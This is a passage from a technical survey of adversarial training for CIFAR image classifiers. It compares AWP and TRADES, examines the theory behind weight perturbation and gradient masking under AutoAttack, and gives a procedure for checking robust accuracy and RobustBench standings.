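| MART with AWP | 84.43% | 60.68% | 54.23% |

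In this experiment, AWP raises the accuracy of TRADES under AutoAttack by 3.09 points, twice as much as it does for PGD training. It also raises the clean accuracy of TRADES by 0.71 points.

The gain in clean accuracy is less certain than the gain in robust accuracy. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reran the comparison and reported 84.42% clean accuracy for TRADES and 84.55% for TRADES-AWP, a difference well within the variation between runs. Under PGD-20 the gain was 3.15 points, close to the original 2.94. The TRADES baseline could also have been a little stronger. Compared with the *Bag of Tricks* result for plain TRADES with the same architecture and weight decay, TRADES-AWP is level on clean images and 2.4 points ahead under AutoAttack.

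For robust self-training on WRN-28-10, which already uses 500,000 extra images, AWP raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.52 points and lowers clean accuracy from 89.69% to 88.25%. This fits the idea that AWP mainly makes up for a shortage of data.

### Choosing γ, and what else fails to work

Both AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP improve robust accuracy noticeably when γ is between 0.001 and 0.005. A smaller γ has too little effect on the loss landscape. At γ = 0.02, the landscape is flattest and the gap between training and test robust accuracy is smallest, but both accuracies fall because such large perturbations make the network hard to train. Yu and colleagues use 0.01 for PGD training and 0.005 for TRADES. For the same 55.39% result with PreAct ResNet-18, the AWP paper gives γ as 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another, so both are worth testing.

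The other settings matter less. Taking 5 or 10 steps instead of one to find the weight perturbation gave almost the same robust accuracy, and so did measuring the perturbation's size with a different norm.

The direction of the perturbation matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues also trained networks with random weight perturbations, which had to be as large as the weights themselves (γ = 1) to flatten the landscape as much as AWP does with γ = 0.005. The random perturbations hardly changed test robust accuracy up to γ = 0.3, and lowered it from γ = 0.6.

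AWP also did better than the standard remedies for overfitting. The next table gives results for PGD training of PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the settings Rice and colleagues found best for each remedy. Cutout blanks out a square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Added to PGD training | Clean | Best, PGD-20 | Last, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.57% | 52.79% | 44.44% |
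| ℓ1 penalty on weights | 82.77% | 51.95% | 48.76% |
| ℓ2 penalty on weights | 81.05% | 51.60% | 47.37% |
| Cutout | 80.99% | 52.78% | 50.37% |
| Mixup | 78.76% | 52.87% | 49.76% |
| AWP | 82.00% | 55.39% | 54.73% |

Every remedy reduces the drop in robust accuracy late in training, but also lowers clean accuracy. Only AWP clearly raises the best checkpoint's robust accuracy, so it does more than replace early stopping.

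### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu and colleagues justify AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average error of a network after someone adds random noise to its weights. Let ρ now stand for the robust error on n training images and ρ_D for the robust error on the whole distribution. Let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight, and P a distribution over weights fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

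$$\mathbb{E}_u[\rho_D(w+u)] \le \rho(w) + \big(\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)] - \rho(w)\big) + 4\sqrt{\tfrac1n\big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P) + \ln\tfrac{2n}{\delta}\big)}$$

The middle term is the average sharpness under noise. Wu and colleagues set σ = α‖w‖, which makes the last term a constant, so only the sharpness separates training error from error on new images. They then observe that the average loss near w cannot exceed the largest loss there. AWP reduces the largest loss, so it should also reduce the average.

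This last step is valid only if the noise stays within the small region around w that AWP searches. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and in a network with d weights its typical length is σ√d, so α must be about γ/√d to keep most of the noise within γ‖w‖. For WRN-28-10, with 36.5 million weights and γ = 0.005, α is about 0.0000008.

Such tiny noise makes the constant enormous. For two Gaussians with the same σ, one centred on w and the other on zero, the KL divergence is 1/(2α²), here about 7 × 10¹¹. With 50,000 training images, this makes the last term about 15,000. The paper prints 1/(2α) for this divergence, which would still make the last term about 14. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound places no useful limit on it in either case. For the last term to drop below 1, the noise would have to be about 76 times as long as the weight vector, and no network would work with that much noise.

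The bound for SAM has related problems. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) states the assumption, shared with Foret and colleagues, that adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not, on average, lower the loss on new data. This is plausible near a good solution but need not hold for every set of weights. The bound in that paper also has a term that grows with the number of weights. For the same network and radius, it comes to about 44 times the largest possible loss.

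Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether a loose bound could still rank methods correctly, using ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared random weight noise, a worst-case perturbation computed on the whole training set, and the usual SAM perturbation computed on 128 images at a time. The bound is tightest for random noise and loosest for the 128-image version, yet only the 128-image version substantially improved test accuracy. They make the same criticism of AWP's bound. Wu and colleagues' own experiment supports it, because the bound describes random perturbations and these did not help.

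*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) derives bounds for worst-case weight changes directly, which avoids the step from average to worst case. Its results cover an attacker who alters the weights, but not one who alters the images. The claim that matters to AWP's users, that training against small worst-case weight changes improves robust accuracy on new images, remains unproved.

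### Is flatness the cause?

Wu and colleagues judged flatness from plots along random directions. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured it as the rise in adversarial loss when the weights change. They averaged the rise over ten random changes of half the norm of each layer, and separately took the largest rise from ten adversarial changes with γ = 0.00075. Across all their models on CIFAR-10, the average rise had a correlation of 0.85 with adversarial loss on test images. The worst-case rise, which is closer to what AWP minimises, had a correlation of only 0.54, partly because it is more sensitive to the chosen size of the weight change.

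The table shows some of their ResNet-18 models. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on the first 1,000 test images. AutoAugment applies a learned set of alterations to the training images, and label noise deliberately makes some labels wrong. SiLU is a smooth activation function.

| Method | Robust, end of training | Robust, early stopping | Average rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
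| PGD training | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| AT-AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| AutoAugment | 46.0% | 46.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Label noise | 43.8% | 44.5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| SiLU | 40.0% | 46.3% | 1.71 | 4.20 |

AWP flattens the loss landscape by both measures. But AutoAugment and label noise have a much smaller worst-case rise in loss without searching for the worst case, and the SiLU network is more robust than the baseline despite being sharper on average. Early stopping removes most of the differences in robust accuracy. AT-AWP is then one point ahead of PGD training, but 1,000 images are too few to establish that lead.

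Better evidence that flatness improves robust accuracy comes from Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions without reference to attacks. It raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 37.2% to 41.4%, though it may also change things other than flatness. In ordinary training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a counterexample to the idea that flatter networks generalise better. A network trained with SAM on large batches was flatter than one trained without SAM on small batches, but had a higher test error on CIFAR-10 (6.80% against 6.17%) and CIFAR-100 (28.31% against 25.06%).

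To test how AWP works, Yu and colleagues computed the weight perturbation from only some of the attacked images. Robust overfitting disappeared when they used only images with a low loss, but it remained, and robust accuracy got worse, when they used only images with a high loss. If general resistance to weight changes were the reason AWP helps, perturbations computed from high-loss images should have helped somewhat too. They conclude that AWP works mainly by stopping the network from fitting attacked images whose loss is already low.

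In a companion paper, *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained without weight perturbation and dropped images according to each image's adversarial loss. Robust overfitting disappeared when they dropped the low-loss images but not when they dropped the high-loss ones. They also found no robust overfitting when ε was small. Their explanation is that the network becomes more robust as training proceeds, so some attacks become too weak for it, and fitting those images does harm.

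They then kept all the images but scaled up any loss below a threshold, which amounts to a higher learning rate on easy images. This ended robust overfitting under PGD-20 on PreAct ResNet-18, where robust accuracy was 56.90% at the best checkpoint and 56.87% at the last. Under AutoAttack, however, the best accuracy was 28.12%, against 47.99% for plain PGD training. The absence of a late drop in accuracy therefore does not show that a network is robust. Unlike loss scaling, AWP is still robust under AutoAttack, so it must do more than keep the loss on easy images high.

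Other researchers explain robust overfitting differently. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* attributes it to memorising one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. It traces the problem to images with a high loss, whereas Yu and colleagues found the opposite by removing them. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) examines how flat the loss is when the images change, rather than the weights. On real images, the loss of an adversarially trained network was flat within the training ε but very sharp just outside it, as if the network had memorised a small safe zone around each training image. These explanations could be partly compatible, since a weight perturbation makes any kind of memorising harder.

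### Successors to AWP

Yu and colleagues turned their finding into a method called robust weight perturbation. On CIFAR-10, it computes v only from images whose adversarial loss is at most 1.7, meaning the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 18%. Few images qualify early in training, so the method often leaves the weights unchanged. Later it takes up to ten steps, stopping sooner if the loss of every image in the batch exceeds 1.7. The table gives results for WRN-34-10. C&W is a PGD attack that targets the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the wrong classes.

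| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-AWP | 85.67% | 58.57% | 55.78% |
| PGD training with robust weight perturbation | 86.86% | 62.87% | 56.62% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.55% | 59.20% | 55.92% |
| TRADES with robust weight perturbation | 86.14% | 60.45% | 58.07% |

The new method gains 1.2 to 1.6 points of clean accuracy over AWP, which suggests that using hard images to compute the weight perturbation accounts for some of the clean accuracy lost with AWP. The robust gain for PGD training looks inflated under PGD-20, because it falls from 4.30 points there to 0.84 under C&W. For TRADES, the gain holds under both attacks. The companion paper's version, with a threshold of 1.5, reached 54.65% under AutoAttack with PGD training on WRN-34-10. That is 0.6 points above Wu and colleagues' figure for AT-AWP, although the two come from different experiments.

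Recent papers mostly build on AWP instead of replacing it. *GRAPE* (2026) groups AWP with methods that stabilise training in a network of fixed size, and combines the same idea with a network whose hidden layers grow during training. *SAFE* (2026) applies AWP to brain-computer interfaces with federated learning, in which each participant trains on private data and shares only the model. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) deals with fine-tuning models that link images and text. Both *SAFE* and *The Geometry of Robustness* still explain AWP by the flatness of the loss landscape, despite the evidence from selective perturbation.

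Other work uses weight perturbation to protect against real faults in the weights, such as noise in analog chips. This requires large perturbations, which *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) found cause vanishing gradients in SAM. Varying the perturbation size during training reduced the problem, both for SAM and for random noise. AWP also fails when γ is too large, but by default it keeps γ constant throughout training.

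## Checking that the robust accuracy is real

The measured robust accuracy of Yu and colleagues' network with scaled-up losses fell by about half when AutoAttack replaced PGD-20. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because one attack can miss perturbations that another would find. If an image counts as robust only when the model withstands every attack, adding attacks can lower the measured figure but not raise it.

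Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed perturbation changes a prediction. One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies between the two. But its designers trained it for such proofs, and its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues warn that the proven figure for other models is often far too low to be useful. The practical test for a TRADES model is therefore a set of strong and varied attacks.

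### One TRADES model under several attacks

The WRN-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues trained with β = 6 has 84.92% clean accuracy. The table shows its robust accuracy at ε = 0.031. The two PGD figures come from Zhang and colleagues. The others come from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack.

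| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 56.61% |
| PGD-1000 | 56.43% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 55.28% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss, nine target classes | 53.10% |
| FAB, nine target classes | 53.45% |
| Square Attack | 59.43% |
| AutoAttack (the last four together) | 53.08% |

Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 broke only 18 more of the 10,000 test images, while AutoAttack broke another 335. Twenty steps of 0.003 cover 0.06, nearly twice ε, so PGD-20 can reach the edge of the allowed box. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, often at a lower value than a better attack can reach. They therefore call the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

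AutoAttack's four parts search in different ways:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress has stalled. After each halving it restarts from the best image so far.
- The second Auto-PGD attack uses another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
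- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, instead of the highest loss within ε.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, judging only by the model's output scores.

On the TRADES model, the better step sizes lowered robust accuracy by 1.15 points compared with PGD-1000, and the targeted DLR attack lowered it by another 2.18. Cross-entropy pushes an image towards the wrong classes in proportion to their current probabilities. If a cat photograph looks slightly like a dog, the attack mostly pushes it towards "dog", even if it could reach the boundary with "deer" but not the one with "dog". The targeted DLR attack finds such cases because it tries each wrong class separately. The other three attacks together broke only two images that it had missed.

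*Less is More* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on three other robust models. The first two attacks accounted for nearly all the successes, and on a WRN-28-10 they took 556 of the 2,449 seconds that all four took for 1,000 images. Dropping Square Attack to save time would still be a mistake, because it raised the share of successful attacks from 75.6% to 86.5% on a fourth model, whose gradients are masked.

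### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model seem more robust than it is, because attacks that rely on its gradients fail. Overconfidence can cause it. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no predictions on clean or attacked images, so true robustness stays the same. But the probability of "dog" is now about e^(−200), which a computer rounds to zero in the usual number format. The cross-entropy gradient is then also zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

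The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k\neq y} s_k - s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

s_y is the score of the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat photograph the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, with or without the factor of 100. The targeted version replaces the best wrong class with a chosen one and changes the denominator slightly.

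A ResNet-18 by Atzmon and colleagues scored 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but 40.22% under AutoAttack. When Croce and Hein divided the model's output scores by a constant, ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate result. Across the 49 deterministic models they tested, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13.

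In another form of masking, the gradients are large but change direction over very short distances, so each step of PGD undoes part of the last. Rescaling the scores does not help with this. The usual check for both forms is to compare gradient attacks with one that uses no gradients. An attacker who can see the gradients has more information and should do better. This holds for the TRADES model, which keeps 59.43% robust accuracy under Square Attack, a gradient-free method, but only 53.10% under the best gradient attack. The check is less clear on the handwritten digits of MNIST. At ε = 0.3, Square Attack was the strongest attack on most models, including TRADES, where it left 92.97% robust accuracy compared with 93.58% for the best gradient attack.

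Zhang and colleagues had earlier run a similar check on CIFAR-10, testing their β = 1 model on adversarial images computed on other networks. The model scored 87.60% on images made to fool an ordinary network and 70.14% on images made to fool a PGD-trained one, against 48.90% under PGD-1000 on its own gradients. Attacks that use a model's own gradients should lower its accuracy more than transferred attacks do, and here they did.

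### What RobustBench admits

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench's rules to keep out models that defeat standard attacks without being robust. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, always give the same output for the same image, and compute that output without running an optimisation. A public paper must describe the method, and the developers must share the model's weights. RobustBench then runs AutoAttack itself. It may temporarily list a model whose weights are not shared, but marks it as unverified.

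The rule against randomness is justified. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that Square Attack can partly get through gradient masking, but a simple randomised ensemble of several masked models easily defeats the attack. Such ensembles reached nearly the best AutoAttack scores of their time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Even a model that meets the rules may need an adaptive attack, designed for that particular defence. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have run. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a model with an unusual activation function, k-Winners-Take-All. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.40%. RobustBench lists the warning for the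 TRADES model as "Unknown", but the individual attack results show that Square Attack lowered its robust accuracy by at most 0.02 points, which is below the warning threshold.

RobustBench also accepts stronger attacks from outside and lists the lowest known accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. The largest corrections are for networks with unusual parts. A model with a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Models with MeanSparse, an extra operation inserted into a trained network, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.78% to 42.25% on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list. A newer attack, MALT, lowered the accuracy of a leading CIFAR-100 model with an ordinary architecture by 0.01 percentage points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that an attack based on BETA gives almost the same estimates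 as AutoAttack. TRADES and AWP change the training without changing the network's architecture, so AutoAttack should be reliable for most models trained with them.

### TRADES runs that look too good

Training alone can still cause gradient masking. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. For each run they kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. Two runs that differed only in the random seed gave these results at ε = 8/255:

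| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD-10 | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable run scores higher on clean images and under PGD-10, but its robust accuracy is about half that of the other run. Its false gain of 4.3 points under PGD-10 is larger than the 3.5 points that AWP added to PGD training on CIFAR-100. Square Attack reveals the fault because it causes the model to misclassify more images than any of the gradient attacks do.

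#### How often it happens

Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least eight points above its accuracy under Square Attack. They trained ten networks at each setting on CIFAR-100 and counted the unstable ones:

| β | Batch 128, rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
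| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A low β, a small batch, a high learning rate and a larger number of classes all make the fault more likely. With a batch size of 256, one of six runs on CIFAR-10 was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1, all three at β = 3 and none of three at β = 6.

These runs kept the learning rate constant, whereas most trainers lower it late in training. With learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150 on CIFAR-100, all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, averaging 28.80% under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack, but all three at β = 3 were stable. If seven runs in ten still failed at β = 3, the chance of getting three stable runs would be only about 3%, so the cuts probably help. The table may therefore overstate the risk for a normal training run at β = 3, but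 not at β = 1.

A sweep over β that relies on PGD alone may therefore make the low values look better than they are.

#### The explanation

The TRADES attack pushes the clean and attacked predictions apart, and the weight update pulls them back together. Li and colleagues argue that the update can do this by making the attack fail instead of by making the network robust. In the unstable run, training accuracy on attacked images suddenly caught up with accuracy on clean ones. In some epochs it was even higher, though a working attack should not make images easier to classify. Plots of the loss around an image were also much more jagged than in the regular run.

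At some individual updates in epoch 102, when the trouble began, the weight gradient of the KL term spiked sharply, while that of the clean cross-entropy stayed fairly steady. The direction of the total gradient changed abruptly at the same updates.

An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation more strongly. They kept the TRADES loss but generated the attacked images with ordinary PGD against the true label. The instability disappeared, although clean accuracy fell to 50.26%, about three percentage points below the regular runs. The attack on the KL divergence is therefore part of the cause. However, this does not explain the effect of β, since a lower β gives the KL term less weight but makes instability more common.

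Adding AWP did not help, as all ten runs at β = 1 and all ten at β = 3 were unstable. The runs at β = 3 averaged 31.80% under PGD-10 and 16.23% under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues suggest that flattening the landscape in general leaves small rugged areas in place. AWP also flattens the loss as the weights change, while the ruggedness here appears as the image changes. The TRADES-AWP gains on CIFAR-10 in the previous section also hold under AutoAttack, so they do not depend on PGD.

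#### A warning measure and a remedy

To catch the fault during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), a measure of whether an attack has finished its work. For a clean image x and an attacked image x′,

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x') = \epsilon\,\|\nabla L(x')\|_1 - \langle x'-x,\ \nabla L(x')\rangle$$

where L is the cross-entropy and the gradient is with respect to the image. Each pixel value contributes the size of its gradient times the distance it could still move in the gradient's direction. Suppose ε is 8 levels and the gradient for one value is 0.5 per level. If the attack has already raised the value by 8, the contribution is 8 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.5 = 0. If it has lowered the value by 8, the contribution is 4 + 4 = 8, because the gradient now points the other way. A high FOSC means that the attack stopped far from where the gradient leads.

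FOSC jumped in the unstable run while PGD-10 accuracy hardly changed. But FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it cannot detect gradient masking caused by overconfident outputs.

Li and colleagues saw some unstable runs recover by themselves after a sudden drop in clean training accuracy, apparently because a difficult batch caused a large update that moved the weights out of the bad region. To reproduce this recovery deliberately, their method computes FOSC on the validation images after every epoch. If FOSC exceeds a threshold, the trainer adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch and does not save the current checkpoint. The table gives average results for β = 3 on CIFAR-100.

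| Runs | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Same seeds as unstable, with noise | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

The noise restored normal robustness and barely reduced clean accuracy. Raising β to 6 and lowering the learning rate on schedule is simpler. This gave 55.72% clean accuracy and 24.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, and none of the three runs was unstable.

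There seems to have been little follow-up. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) builds FOSC into a testing tool that looks for gradient masking before running compute-heavy attacks. Talluri reports that the tool's preliminary check was right about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure does not measure how many masked models the check missed.

### A checking procedure

1. Choose β and the checkpoint on held-out training images. Rice and colleagues point out that the best published TRADES result relied on choosing the checkpoint by its robust accuracy on the test images.
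2. Use the same ε for every model in a comparison. Some RobustBench entries, including TRADES, use 0.031 instead of 8/255.
3. Run Square Attack as well as PGD on the held-out images before accepting a checkpoint. Masking raises the PGD score, so choosing by PGD alone favours masked checkpoints.
4. Train at least three seeds, test each one and report the average. If one run in ten is faulty, three runs will all look normal 73% of the time, so good results from other seeds do not clear an untested model.
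5. Run the full AutoAttack on the test images for both the best and the last checkpoint.
6. If AutoAttack prints a warning, or the network has unusual parts, try an adaptive attack. More restarts of Square Attack are an easy start.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on classifiers for marked ballots, found two further signs of trouble: gradients of exactly zero, and attack results that did not change monotonically as ε grew. A larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε.

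| Bad sign | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack breaks many more images than PGD | Gradient masking | Reject the checkpoint; retrain with a higher β or a lower learning rate |
| PGD accuracy is far above AutoAttack, but Square Attack is weak | PGD's loss or step size suits the model badly | Report the AutoAttack figure |
| Many gradients are exactly zero | Overconfident outputs | Attack with the DLR loss or rescale the scores |
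| Robust accuracy rises as ε grows | The attack is failing | Change the step size, the loss or the attack |
| Training accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones | The training attack has stopped working | Check FOSC and go back to an earlier checkpoint |
| One seed is several points better under PGD only | An unstable run | Test that seed with Square Attack |
| The last checkpoint is much worse than the best under AutoAttack too | Robust overfitting | Stop earlier or add AWP |

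## Where the two methods stand on CIFAR benchmarks

RobustBench runs the same AutoAttack on every model it lists, so its figures are easier to compare than those of separate papers. The table shows its standings from early April 2026. The standings were probably unchanged in July, when Bunzel counted the same number of robust models as in April, 98 for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100.

| Data and method | Network | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
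|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | WRN-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES-AWP | WRN-34-10 | None | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training with AWP | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled | 88.25% | 60.04% |
| CIFAR-10, leader | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
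| CIFAR-100, AWP | WRN-34-10 | None | 60.38% | 28.86% |
| CIFAR-100, leader | WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 75.22% | 42.67% |

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, TRADES ranks 67th and TRADES-AWP ranks 56th. On CIFAR-100, AWP ranks 30th, and RobustBench lists neither the original TRADES model nor the model from Mądry and colleagues. The TRADES entry uses ε = 0.031, and the others use 8/255.

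TRADES's nine-point lead over PGD adversarial training is misleading because the PGD entry is an old model by Mądry and colleagues. In the AWP experiments, PGD training with the same architecture as TRADES reached 52.60%, within half a point of the TRADES result.

The leading models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both still use the TRADES loss, as Huang, Chen and Lin point out in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). The CIFAR-10 leader is a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues. The CIFAR-100 leader comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023).

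The leaderboard also lags behind published results. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. With the TRADES loss and 50 million synthetic images, their largest model reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Both results beat the leaderboard's top entries.

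### Training on images without labels

Every model in the table with more than 57% robust accuracy used extra training images. The TRADES loss is well suited to these images because neither its robustness term nor its training attack requires labels.

The robustness term cannot train a classifier alone, because a network that gives every image the same output reduces it to zero. Robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues used for their 2019 entry in the table, therefore takes substitute labels, called pseudo-labels, from an ordinary classifier. For an unlabelled image u with pseudo-label ŷ, the loss is:

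$$-\ln f(u)_{\hat y} + \beta \max_{\|u'-u\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(u)\,\|\,f(u')\big)$$

A wrong pseudo-label affects only the clean term of the TRADES loss. In the earlier cat example, the clean probabilities were 0.80 for cat and 0.15 for dog, and the loss at β = 6 was 0.223 for the clean term plus 3.252 for the robustness term. If the pseudo-label were "dog", the clean term would rise to −ln 0.15 = 1.897, but the robustness term would stay the same. PGD adversarial training would use the wrong label twice, first to make the photograph look less like a dog and then to train the network to call the result a dog.

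The share of wrong pseudo-labels depends on the dataset. The ordinary WRN-28-10 that Wang, Pang and colleagues used for labelling correctly classifies 96.15% of CIFAR-10 test images but only 80.47% of CIFAR-100 test images. They reduced labelling errors by generating five million images and keeping the 20% in each class with the most confident predictions.

A generator that produces images of a requested class makes pseudo-labels unnecessary. With one million generated images, using such a generator raised clean accuracy from 89.76% to 91.12% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 62.45% to 63.35%. Part of the gain may come from image quality, since the class-specific images were slightly closer to real ones.

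### The recipe behind the leading models

Wang, Pang and colleagues kept an existing training recipe almost unchanged and replaced its image generator with a better one. Both generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. The new one was trained only on the CIFAR training images, and RobustBench does not mark synthetic images from such a generator as extra data.

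Each epoch still has 50,000 images. With one million generated images available, 15,000 of these are real and 35,000 are generated, a ratio of 3 to 7. With larger collections, the ratio is 2 to 8. The loss is TRADES with β = 5, and the training attack takes ten steps of 2/255.

The recipe also uses weight averaging. After each update, the trainer mixes the current weights w into a running average:

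$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.995\,\bar w + 0.005\,w$$

The finished model uses the averaged weights, which mostly reflect the last few hundred updates. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a form of weight averaging in 2018 and found that it leads to wider, flatter regions of the loss. AWP also aims for flatter regions, but unlike averaging, it needs an additional gradient. Wang, Pang and colleagues did not test their recipe without averaging, so we don't know how much averaging contributed to the gain.

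Their main CIFAR-10 runs differ in more than the number of images:

| Network | Generated images | Batch size | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 1,024 | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 2,048 | 1,600 | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,048 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
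| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 5 million | 512 | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 1,024 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

It would be easy to credit the rise from 63.35% to 67.31% on WRN-28-10 to having 20 times as many images. But other runs in the same paper allow a breakdown of those 3.96 points:

1. Going from 1 million to 20 million images, with the batch size at 512 and 400 epochs, raised robust accuracy to 64.27%.
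2. A run with batches of 2,048 and a slightly smaller share of real images scored 63.69%.
3. Extending that run from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the figure to 67.31%.

Longer training therefore accounts for 3.62 of the 3.96 points. The additional images still matter because they increase the gain from longer training. Increasing training from 400 to 800 epochs added about two points with 20 million images, while doubling both the epochs and the batch size added only 0.6 points with one million.

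The effect of batch size is less clear. In a separate test with five million images, robust accuracy rose from 63.90% to 65.50% as the batch size grew from 128 to 2,048. But the run at 512 scored 1.2 points higher than another run with the same stated settings, so something else probably differed.

Huang and colleagues have since added a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features on attacked images towards those of a frozen diffusion model. With 20 million generated images, the term raised WRN-28-10's clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.31% to 67.86%.

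### What each ingredient contributes

We cannot separate the effects of the loss, the data and the network using the leaderboard, because its entries differ in several of these at once. Matched experiments change one and keep the rest fixed. For example, in *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained PGD, TRADES and AT-AWP models for 200 epochs under the same schedule and averaged the results over three seeds. The next table combines their results with those of Wang, Pang and colleagues and the original TRADES-AWP comparison, all given as changes in percentage points on CIFAR-10.

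| Change | Kept fixed | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training to TRADES, β = 6 | WRN-28-4, no extra images | +1.21 | +0.41 |
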